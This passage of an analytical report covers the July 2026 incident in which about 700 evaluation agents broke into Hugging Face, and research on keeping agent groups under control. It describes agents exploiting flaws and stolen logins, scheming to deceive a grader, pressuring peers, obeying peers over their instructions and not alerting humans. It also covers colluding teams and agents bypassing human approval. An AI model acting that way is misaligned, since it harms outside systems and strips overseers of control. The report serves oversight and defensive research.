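The change from start to finish in the last row was not statistically significant. Zarov and colleagues suggest that agents reported less because training never rewarded them for telling outsiders. The sacrifice formula also predicts less reporting, since a report takes time and does nothing for the teammates' scores. But an agent rewarded only for its own work would have no reason to report either. The researchers didn't have enough computing power to train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether sharing the reward caused the decline.

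## What the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident shows

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each agent was a separate run of a cybersecurity evaluation, with its own task and score, and OpenAI intended each to work alone. They were not subagents of one orchestrator, and OpenAI was not running them in Codex or any other coding product. Unlike ordinary subagents, each agent had its own score to lose, so the incident is a better test of whether agents will make sacrifices for each other.

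### From a request for help to an attack

The evaluation, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a secret code. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of runs without the safeguards it uses in its products. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records of the following week in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

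Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where other agents could see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. They misused shared software and exploited security flaws to communicate and reach the internet.

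Within hours, the agents had worked out how to get the correct codes without solving the tasks. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to believe that the grader would also check how they found the codes, so they put much of their effort into ways to deceive it. Some hoped to find information about the grader at Hugging Face, and on 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet. Hundreds of agents joined the attack the next day. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part, though some perhaps only briefly.

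According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the attack a day later.

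The agents gained nothing from this, because OpenAI's grader checked only the submitted code and they could have passed with the codes they already had. New agents picked up from the shared notes the false belief that the grader was strict, much as a mistaken design document can mislead a swarm of coding agents. The agent that became the main coordinator, for example, read this claim in its predecessor's messages.

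### Tasks that no model had solved

Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model before the incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved.

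Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be possible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which would be at least 269 tasks. Either that estimate is too high, or models had already passed some of these tasks by other means.

Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board. They had more time to run out of legitimate ideas and to notice other agents. Impossible tasks can explain why the agents looked for another way to pass, but not why agents with different tasks helped each other.

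### Delegation without an orchestrator

One agent did much of the delegating. It had the same task as the agent that had first asked for help but a much larger budget, so the older agent sent over its notes. The coordinator reasoned that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". It sent hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often passed on parts of the work. Wijk and colleagues found that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with this coordinator. But it sent only about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, so the group didn't depend on one leader the way Cursor's swarm depends on a root planner.

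The agents also developed rules for claiming a job, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. One agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to a teammate who wasn't answering. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and went ahead when nobody objected. The file's owner later thanked it. Another agent gave its peers only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan.

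Coordination often failed. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent was blocking a shared queue with its programs and had ignored requests to pause. Agents also made overconfident predictions about when their environments would restart, and one persuaded others to hurry their plans because of a restart that didn't come. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that no agent would have reached alone, but they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

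### Experiments that could end an agent's own run

Some of the group's research required an agent to risk failing its own task. In one early case, an agent volunteered for a test that might crash its environment permanently, and promised to report the result. Its record ends right after the test. Over the next ten minutes, other agents expressed growing worry and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

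The coordinator later appointed recruiters, long-running agents that looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to run such experiments. Some agents came under considerable pressure. One, KAM1196A, had promised to take part in a test and then tried to delay it by two hours. Another agent told it that its score was already lost and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A noted that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but decided to keep its promise. Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the test.

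Several of the volunteers thought they had little to lose, because they had seen the correct code for their task without solving it and believed the grader would reject them for that.

By contrast, an agent called 49903 called off one of these experiments a few minutes before its own submission. It had proposed an earlier version, intended to reveal how the grader worked, and other agents had tried it. The version it was now considering was more ambitious. It put the risk of spoiling its submission at more than 10%, perhaps more than 20%, and estimated that the experiment would help in fewer than 5% of cases.

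### Agents that hesitated

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that refused to take part in what it called malicious activity. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use the stolen access.

A third agent asked on the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access. A peer vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get around security), and the agent obeyed. Judging by its name, this peer was the agent that had found the Hugging Face login details. It evidently considered it unethical to deceive a person, but not to break into a company's systems.

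More often, the agents talked themselves out of their doubts. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". OpenAI describes another that paused because it recognised it should not harm real systems, after which a different agent told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

No agent alerted a human. In all the records, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought it wasn't their job, some saw no way to reach anyone, and some reported the problem to the message board instead. Unlike the agents in the Avalon-M1 tests, which had somebody specific to tell, these agents would have had to find a way to report to a human, and none tried.

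### What outsiders could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover just over 90% of the activity on the board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, often through their own subagents. The assistants made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that the assistants had misled them.

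OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues write that they point out every omission important to their conclusions, and one of these concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. They didn't study how the behaviour arose in training, and they couldn't run new tests on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. Public information about the model's training therefore comes from OpenAI, which was investigating itself.

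The investigators did have the agents' written reasoning. Their assistants looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour and labelled each with every motive it expressed:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Useful infrastructure or login details | 66 |
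| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting their target program | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

At least 54 of these 100 agents joined without mentioning an assignment or helping others as a reason. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check the labels in detail, and an agent's stated reasons may leave out habits it learned in training.

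### Habits from training with a collaboration tool

OpenAI's explanation is that agents generalised from training with its official collaboration tool. If so, we would expect them to have improvised ways to communicate when the tool was absent, even before the evaluation.

On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note asking whether anyone had a file it needed for its task but hadn't been given. The next day, other agents began to find such notes, and over time they added their own. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data with each other, became much more frequent.

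The rise in serious cases is better evidence of reinforcement than of generalisation. An agent that gets a missing file from a stranger can finish its task and earn a reward, so training makes it more likely to ask strangers again, whatever first led it to ask. OpenAI says training reinforced the use of improvised channels. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

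How the habit began is less certain. OpenAI found that an agent would often save a note for its own use, or to test a system, and that another agent would then find it and realise it wasn't alone. A model that had never used a collaboration tool might do the same. To isolate the tool's effect, OpenAI would have to train a similar model without it, and its technical report describes no such comparison.

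The research model made up 95% of the attackers, which fits OpenAI's explanation, since this was the model trained for collaboration. But the public reports don't give the number of runs for each model, so we can't tell from this share which model was more likely to join.

Training with the tool could explain why agents recognised other agents so quickly and reacted with such excitement. One wrote, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". It is less clear that such training could explain why an agent would give up its own score, because a subagent doesn't have one.

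### A shared reward

OpenAI might also have trained agents in groups where each agent submitted an answer and all of them shared a reward. Sharing a reward can reinforce making sacrifices for the group. The ExploitGym agents did not share a score, so they would have had to keep making such sacrifices without a shared reward.

If this explanation is right, agents should weigh the benefit to the whole group, and some did. KAM1196A concluded that its sacrifice was rational in "expected aggregate". Another agent set up an experiment, noting that it would never see the result and that this was altruistic. Any of the roughly 1,200 agents looking for a way past the grader could have free-ridden by working only on its own task and waiting for the others to succeed. Wijk and colleagues didn't notice agents doing this, although a few remained focused on their own tasks. The lack of observed free-riding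 fits the explanation but only weakly supports it, because a shared reward can also encourage free-riding.

The main weakness is that OpenAI has publicly described subagent training but not training of this kind. We can't settle the question from the behaviour either, as Claude Fable 5's sacrifices in Malenfant's experiment showed.

Agent 49903's decision to call off the experiment also has more than one possible explanation. It may have cared only about the group and judged that the experiment was unlikely to teach the group much. But the experiment would also have tested a method that 49903 could have used to pass its own task, so it may have been considering only its own chances of passing.

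### Orders from other agents

An agent trained as a subagent might treat a request on a message board as an instruction, even from a stranger. An OpenAI researcher suggested something similar to Wijk and colleagues, and OpenAI reports that agents "did not consistently distrust goals" they received from others.

If agents sacrificed their runs mainly out of obedience, the sacrifices should have followed orders and pressure, and the history of the grader experiments partly supports this. Agents largely lost interest after the first attempts on 9 July, and the experiments resumed when the coordinator made them a priority and appointed recruiters. One agent's reason for agreeing to a test was "We should obey collective". Another worried about wasting its very large remaining budget, but gave in when its peers told it to sacrifice its run immediately.

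The first wave of experiments began with a suggestion, before the coordinator had assigned anyone to the work. Only 25 of the 100 agents who joined in the busiest hour mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Agents also ignored requests to pause, argued with recruiters and vetoed plans. On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, at least 19 agents adopted a way of signing messages to prove who had written them. They evidently cared who was giving the orders, although at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

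Simple obedience also doesn't explain why the agents disobeyed OpenAI. Their original instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw, and they discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. They must have given their peers' requests more weight than the rules of the task, at least after the task came to seem impossible.

*When models identify as a swarm* suggests that agents may have joined the attack because reading and writing on the board led them to see themselves as members of a group. The evidence for this identity is a handful of phrases from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI quotes one agent that noticed it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. If the identity had developed gradually, agents that had been on the board longer should have been more willing to join. Yet those that discovered the board during the attack joined very quickly. They may have adopted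 the identity within minutes, or they may have copied what everyone else was doing.

### Help in return for help

Agents might also have helped because they expected help in return. If so, we would expect them to bargain, favour useful partners and stop helping when nobody could reciprocate.

Agents sometimes traded with each other. One offered to run a process that might help another get its target program replaced if the other did the same in return, and the other agreed. OpenAI also reports that agents offered their expertise in exchange for help. But Wijk and colleagues found that explicit trades were a very small part of the activity, and that agents usually shared discoveries freely.

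A looser form of reciprocity fits better. One agent considered doing work that would not benefit its own task but might free another agent to find a method everyone could use. This only required the group to keep sharing, even if no particular partner repaid the agent. The table's label for helping peers also covers returning favours, so the figure of 21 doesn't distinguish this motive from generosity.

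Reciprocity is least able to explain what agents did at the end of their runs. Several passed on their notes as their budgets ran out, and others ran experiments whose results would reach the board only after they had stopped. These agents could not expect anything in return, so reciprocity could explain their behavior only if they were following a general habit of sharing, regardless of how long they had left.

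### Little left to lose

The simplest explanation is that each agent was trying to pass its own task, had run out of legitimate ways to do so, and had little reason to hold back. If so, we would expect these agents to have mostly unsolved tasks, to talk mostly about their own results, and to take risks for the group only when their own prospects were poor.

Most of the evidence fits. Unsolved tasks dominated the board, and 97 of the 100 agents in the table wanted information about the grader. According to the same rough analysis, about 60% of them were mainly trying to understand the grader, and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Recruiters looked for agents near the end of their budgets. The agent with the very large budget agreed to sacrifice its run after concluding that its prospects were "maybe already near zero".

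These agents also had a common interest, because each believed it needed a way past the same grader. Work that helped the group often helped the agent doing it. This can explain how hundreds of agents with different tasks came to cooperate without caring about each other.

But an agent that cares only about its own score has no reason to help once it can no longer succeed. By the sacrifice inequality, even slight concern for the others' scores would be enough to make it help then, but the self-interest explanation assumes no such concern. One agent had already retrieved the code for its own task from the target program, but still told the board that it matched the code the group had worked out. An agent interested only in its own score would also have been tempted to leave the risky research to others.

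Most agents probably joined because they wanted to pass an impossible task, and they probably turned to each other so readily because training had rewarded improvised communication. The last-minute experiments also required some willingness to help or obey, but not necessarily a strong one, because most of the volunteers whose reasoning is public thought they were giving up very little. Wijk and colleagues don't report how many agents with a good chance of passing gave it up for the group. A high number would be much stronger evidence of a learned habit of self-sacrifice than any of the published examples.

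## Keeping a group of agents within its instructions

Developers usually test a model by giving one agent one task. Such a test can show whether the agent breaks a rule on its own, but not whether it would do so after many other agents told it the rule didn't matter. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack hesitated until a peer urged them on, so a test without peers might have rated them as cautious. A group can also go wrong without any bad advice because of how it divides the work.

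### The same model, alone and in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 jobs to single agents and to teams running on the same model. Ten jobs were consultancy proposals, each modelled on a case in which a US federal agency took action against a company. In one, the client is a regional bank that wants higher profits, and the lender in the real case had pursued them through discriminatory loans. The other two jobs were to write software. One program had to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, using data in which false stories were more popular. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

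The researchers scored each result for business success and for ethics. For the proposals, an AI judge applied a rubric based on Anthropic's published principles for Claude. For the software, the ethics score depended on how many false articles the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed.

| Team's score minus single agent's score (scale 0–1) | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
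| Consultancy: business | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| Consultancy: ethics | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis: business | +0.16 | +0.01 |
| Sepsis: ethics | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News: business | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| News: ethics | −0.14 | −0.14 |

With Opus 4.1, teams got better business results than single agents but behaved less ethically in all three settings. Single agents refused more consultancy jobs, and each refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but 78% of the gap in consultancy ethics scores remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who read 74 proposals also found the teams' work less ethical, scoring it 0.38 on average, compared with 0.72 for single agents.

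Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two causes. When a manager agent divided a job, it often left the ethical limits out of the assignments. Agents with a broad role raised concerns, but those assigned only to project revenue or search the web did not. Single agents, which saw the whole job, always considered ethics in the consultancy tasks. In the news task, they mostly added fixed safeguards, such as filters for sensational headlines, while teams almost never did.

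The second cause was that objections had little effect. In the consultancy teams, agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns and then stopped writing to the agents that had sent them. In one software team, an agent planned to maximise misinformation and asked a colleague for approval. The colleague approved the plan, although it had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

Opus 4.5 nearly closed the gap between teams and single agents on two of the three kinds of task. On the news task, it behaved better than Opus 4.1 both alone and in teams, but the gap stayed the same. Better training of the individual model can therefore improve a team without making it as careful as a single agent. The researchers found no comparable gap in two OpenAI models, but GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even alone, and GPT-5-mini struggled to send emails in the right format. They designed the software tasks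 to make business goals conflict with ethics, so the results can't show how often ordinary projects go wrong in this way.

### Two agents that would each ask first

A group of agents can also escape human control even when each agent would accept that control on its own. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) show this mathematically in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*. Each agent in their model can act, ask a human first, or switch itself off. An agent is "corrigible", or correctable, if it expects asking to be at least as good as the other two options.

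An uncertain agent has a reason to ask, because the human may know that the action is harmful. Suppose the agent expects its action to be worth μ, with a standard deviation of σ, and β measures how often the human chooses badly. If the agent's beliefs follow a normal distribution, it is corrigible when:

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one marketing manager can stop either campaign unless its agent launches it without asking. Both σ and β are 1, so an agent asks if it expects its campaign to be worth no more than 0.5. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, so either would ask if it were the only one. If both campaigns run, they split one budget and are together worth 0.4 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. The first agent then expects these results:

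| First agent's choice | Second agent scraps its campaign | Second agent asks | Second agent launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0.48 | 0.41 | −0.10 |
| Ask | 0.49 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| Scrap | 0 | 0.01 | −0.48 |

For the first agent, asking is best only if the second agent has scrapped its campaign. Otherwise, asking lets the manager run the second campaign alone, which the first agent expects to lose money. The first agent therefore launches without asking. The second agent's best response is to launch too, and both launching is the only outcome in which neither agent would want to switch.

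The formula explains the change if μ and σ describe the difference an agent's action makes, given what the other agent does. Once the second campaign is running, launching the first adds 0.4 times its own value but takes away 0.4 times the second's. The first agent expects this to be worth 0.384, but the limit for asking is now 0.16, so it doesn't ask. If the values of the two campaigns added up, the expected difference would be 0.48 and the limit 0.5, as before, and both agents would still ask. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when values add up this way, individually corrigible agents remain corrigible in a group of any size.

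Expectations alone can have the same effect. In a simpler example from an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries' cyber-defence agents, which earn 6 points each if both wait for approval and 3 each if both act without it. An agent that waits while the other acts earns only 2, so both may act just because each expects the other to.

The theory assumes that agents decide simultaneously, can't communicate and can override the human. It also assumes that the human makes mistakes, because asking a perfect human would never be worse than not asking. A coding harness can remove the option to override by blocking merges that lack human approval. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest designing systems so that the combined result is roughly the sum of the agents' contributions, which in software would favour self-contained modules.

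### Measuring collusion by its effect

Agents may also work for part of the group at the expense of the rest. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measures this by giving a team a joint task with a known best score and calculating the team's regret, which is how far its score falls below the best. One task is to divide software tickets among agents. If the best division earns 100 points and the team earns 88, the regret is 12.

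To see who benefits, the researchers also calculate how much more each agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. If two agents with a private channel could each have earned 1 more point, and the others could each have earned 5 more, the pair's advantage is the difference, 4 points. An AI judge also rates the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in each team a private channel but didn't tell them to favour each other. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models tested, but the judge's rating rose by a point or more in only two. When the researchers told the pair to maximise its own reward, each measure rose in 15 models. Sometimes the agents planned to collude but then chose actions that didn't benefit them, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An overseer that reads only messages could raise a false alarm in these cases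 and miss agents that favour each other without discussing it.

The result for uninstructed pairs is weaker than it sounds. Even if the private channel had no effect, the advantage would rise by chance in about half of the 19 models. A private channel also gives two agents more chances to communicate, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. The method is useful, but it needs a known best outcome and a list of suspects, and a week-long coding project usually has neither.

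### What developers test

Few developers publish group tests of this kind. In late August 2026, Anderson found only two examples in system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. One was Vending Bench Arena, the simulation of competing businesses. The Claude Opus 5 card had the other, a set of basic tests of what groups could do.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the following month. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* describes it as significantly more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol to prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains instructions meant to hijack it. Astra was also less likely to make unauthorised transactions, destroy data or get around controls. OpenAI's tests now include Engagement with Agent Messages, which an agent passes if it discovers a message board but doesn't follow unauthorised instructions there. OpenAI (2026) notes in Astra's system card that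 it updated some alignment tests on 22 September and put the new results in an appendix, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

The message-board test covers a behaviour that mattered in July, but it scores how one agent responds to messages, not what happens when hundreds of agents respond to one another for a week. If 2% of agents comply and start recruiting others, the remaining 98% will soon be reading messages that differ from those in the test.

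### Narrow permissions

Narrow permissions limit the harm an agent can do, whatever its reasons. They matter more in a group because subagents often inherit their parent's access, and agents can pass on what they find. Before the July incident, OpenAI had given agents in many separate runs the same login for an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents could use that login to leave each other notes without breaking into anything.

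Some agents need tighter limits than others. Nakamura and colleagues simulated hospitals in which one agent controlled the shared supplies, and told some agents to damage the joint result. On a scale from 0 to 1, regret was 0.04 to 0.09 in normal operation, 0.07 to 0.20 when the saboteurs ran only ordinary departments, and 0.16 to 0.30 when they included the supply agent. In a coding project, the equivalent of the supply agent might be the one that merges changes or holds the password to the production server.

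Permissions work only as well as the software that enforces them. After agents overloaded the package service in early July, OpenAI removed the shared login and rebuilt the service, which also erased the notes. In less than three days, the agents found another way to leave messages there. OpenAI's technical report calls for several independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw doesn't open the whole system. OpenAI has also restricted network access and moved high-risk code into more isolated virtual machines, but it hasn't published a test of how much these changes would slow a similar group of agents.

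### Tracing an instruction to a user

Permissions don't show whether an allowed action is wanted. An agent with permission to delete files still needs to know whether a request to delete particular files came from someone entitled to make it. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. In July, the agent that paused until a peer told it to go ahead called the peer's message "authorization", although the peer had no authority to give it.

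A harness could prevent this by attaching to every assignment a record of the user's request, the agent that divided it, and each agent that passed part of it on. The receiving agent, or the software around it, would reject an assignment whose record didn't lead back to a user. The harness would have to supply the record, because agents could invent one. Signatures alone are not enough, because the agents that signed their messages in July could prove who had written an order but not that the writer was entitled to give it.

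The same record could include the user's limits. Shen and colleagues found that managers dropped ethical constraints when they divided the work. If every assignment included the original request, the context of the agent writing the news program's ranking code would at least contain the whole purpose. This would add some of the text that delegation is meant to keep out of a subagent's context, although a short list of limits adds little.

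Neither OpenAI nor the research on groups described here reports testing a complete chain of this kind. The closest evidence is from Nakamura and colleagues, who found that checking agents' claims reduced the spread of misinformation by colluding agents. A chain also can't resolve a disagreement between two legitimate users. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats whose interests come first as a choice for people, not a purely technical problem.

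### Reviewing risky actions

An agent may have a legitimate assignment and still choose a dangerous way to do it. In Codex's "auto-review" mode, a second model checks any tool call that needs extra permissions before it runs, and can then block the call or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the July incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

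This is encouraging, but the reviewer only read finished records. In a live run, the agents would have noticed the blocked actions and tried something else. OpenAI also doesn't say how many harmless actions the reviewer would have flagged. If it stopped one harmless action in 50, a swarm taking 100,000 such actions would interrupt its users 2,000 times, and they would probably start approving everything.

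Review by teammates seems to work less well. The reviewers in Shen and colleagues' software teams tended to run existing tests and approve the work, even when it conflicted with their own. The researchers tried adding simple review steps, but these didn't close the ethics gap. A separate reviewer with no stake in finishing the job may be stricter, especially if it runs on a different model. But Anderson points out that monitoring each agent separately can miss harm visible only across the group, so at least one reviewer should see the work as a whole.

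Someone also has to act on a warning. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in its research network. The staff traced it to agents using the package service as a message board, but advised that the evaluation could continue. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to evaluations like this one. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

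### Training agents to refuse and to stop

OpenAI wants future models to need less supervision. It acknowledges that its agents were "not thoroughly discerning about whom they collaborate with" and is building training tasks that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. For example, an agent might earn a reward only if it ignores a message telling it to drop its assignment. Astra's better resistance to prompt injection suggests that models can improve at this. But OpenAI hasn't reported how much the new tasks contributed, or whether they made agents less willing to accept help.

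It is also expanding rewards for agents that recognise a broken task and ask for clarification or stop safely. Earlier training had sometimes rewarded the opposite. One agent had to publish a post with a particular "last updated" time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of its machine and changed the time. It received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely.

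If the new reward is too large, an agent can give up on tasks it might have solved. Suppose solving a task earns 1 point and correctly reporting a broken one earns 0.5. An agent that is 90% sure its task is broken, and would have a 50% chance of solving it otherwise, expects 0.45 points from stopping and 0.05 from continuing, so it rightly stops. On another task, the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the task is broken and a 30% chance that it could solve it if not. It expects 0.25 points from stopping and 0.15 from continuing, so it gives up on a task that may well be possible. If a correct report earned only 0.2, the agent would still stop on the first task but continue on the second.

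If the agent could also cheat on the first task, with a 30% chance of earning the full point, cheating would be worth 0.30 and stopping only 0.18. A reward for stopping therefore works only if the grader can also recognise cheating, and OpenAI says its graders will assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. Developers also need to know which training tasks are broken. They can break some on purpose, for example by removing a necessary file, but that may not prepare an agent for tasks like the 198 in ExploitGym, where even OpenAI couldn't tell whether a task was difficult or impossible.

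### The hundredfold reduction

The largest effect OpenAI has reported came from changing the harness (the software around the model) and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context). After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. With the harness and system prompt from OpenAI's products, this tendency could fall to less than 1% of its level with the short, generic prompts OpenAI uses to evaluate research models. Codex's system prompt encourages agents to stay within bounds. The technical report names the Codex harness in one passage and the ChatGPT harness in another.

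If the result holds up, it matters a lot for coding tools, because their users normally run the model in a product harness. It also suggests that the July agents' behaviour depended heavily on their set-up. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says only that the tendency "can" fall this far. It hasn't published the rates, the number of runs or the results for each model.

A hundredfold reduction could still leave many attacks in a large evaluation. Suppose 20% of agents attacked outside systems with the short prompt and 0.2% did with the product harness. In 30,000 runs, the number of attackers would fall from 6,000 to 60. The message board in July began with one agent's request for help, so 60 attackers might be enough to start another board if they could reach each other.

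OpenAI doesn't say whether the agents in its test could exchange messages. An agent that obeys its system prompt when working alone may stop obeying it after other agents have argued against it for hours, and the agents in July had already found reasons to set aside the rules of their task. The test also changed the harness and the prompt together, so developers who build their own tools can't tell which parts to copy. An experiment that varied the harness and the prompt separately, with and without a shared message board, would answer most of these questions.

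### How much agents should trust each other

All these remedies make agents more careful about whom they obey. But agents in a group also need to change what they are doing when another agent finds a mistake. Anthropic's experiments with lying scouts and hidden facts suggest that no single level of trust can meet both needs.

The right level depends on the stakes. For example, suppose an agent receives 100 messages asking it to change what it is doing. Of these, 95 are useful corrections worth 1 point each, and five are harmful.

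| How the agent treats messages | Useful ones followed | Harmful ones followed | Total if each harmful one costs 10 | Total if each harmful one costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all of them | 95 | 5 | +45 | −405 |
| Is suspicious of all of them | 57 | 1 | +47 | −43 |
| Checks the evidence | 90 | 1 | +80 | −10 |
| Ignores all of them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When mistakes do little harm, an agent that is generally suspicious of its peers' messages does barely better than one that follows them all, because it loses 38 useful corrections to avoid four harmful ones. An agent that checks the evidence does much better. When a mistake would do severe harm, though, even careful checking does worse than ignoring the messages. An agent might therefore accept a bug report from any peer once it has reproduced the bug, but never accept a peer's permission to attack an outside system, however good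 the argument.

This means treating information and authority differently. Any agent can check the claim "the login test fails", but whether "you may use this password" grants permission depends on who says it. An agent that made this distinction could stay open to corrections without adopting a stranger's goals. It would still have to recognise mixed cases, such as a true report that also suggests a forbidden action.

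Agents could also follow requests to stop more readily than requests to go ahead, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than an unauthorised action. In July, one agent dropped a plan to email a stranger after a peer vetoed it, and a rule against obeying peers would have removed that check. But requests to wait also helped the attack. When one agent prepared to copy private data from Hugging Face, it asked the others to hold off, and some waited for its signal. A faulty agent could also stall a project by objecting to everything.

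Training agents to resist manipulation may also have side effects. It may have contributed to Claude forming cartels in Vending Bench Arena. Anderson warns that an agent trained this way may hold more tightly to its current goal, which could make it harder for its users to correct.

People manage the same problem partly through institutions. Courts discount testimony from witnesses with something to gain, and a seller who cheats loses future customers. Anthropic notes that agents have no equivalent yet. A harness could record which agents' reports proved correct, but a new subagent has no history, and the record of one copy of a model may be a poor guide to the reliability of another copy with different information.
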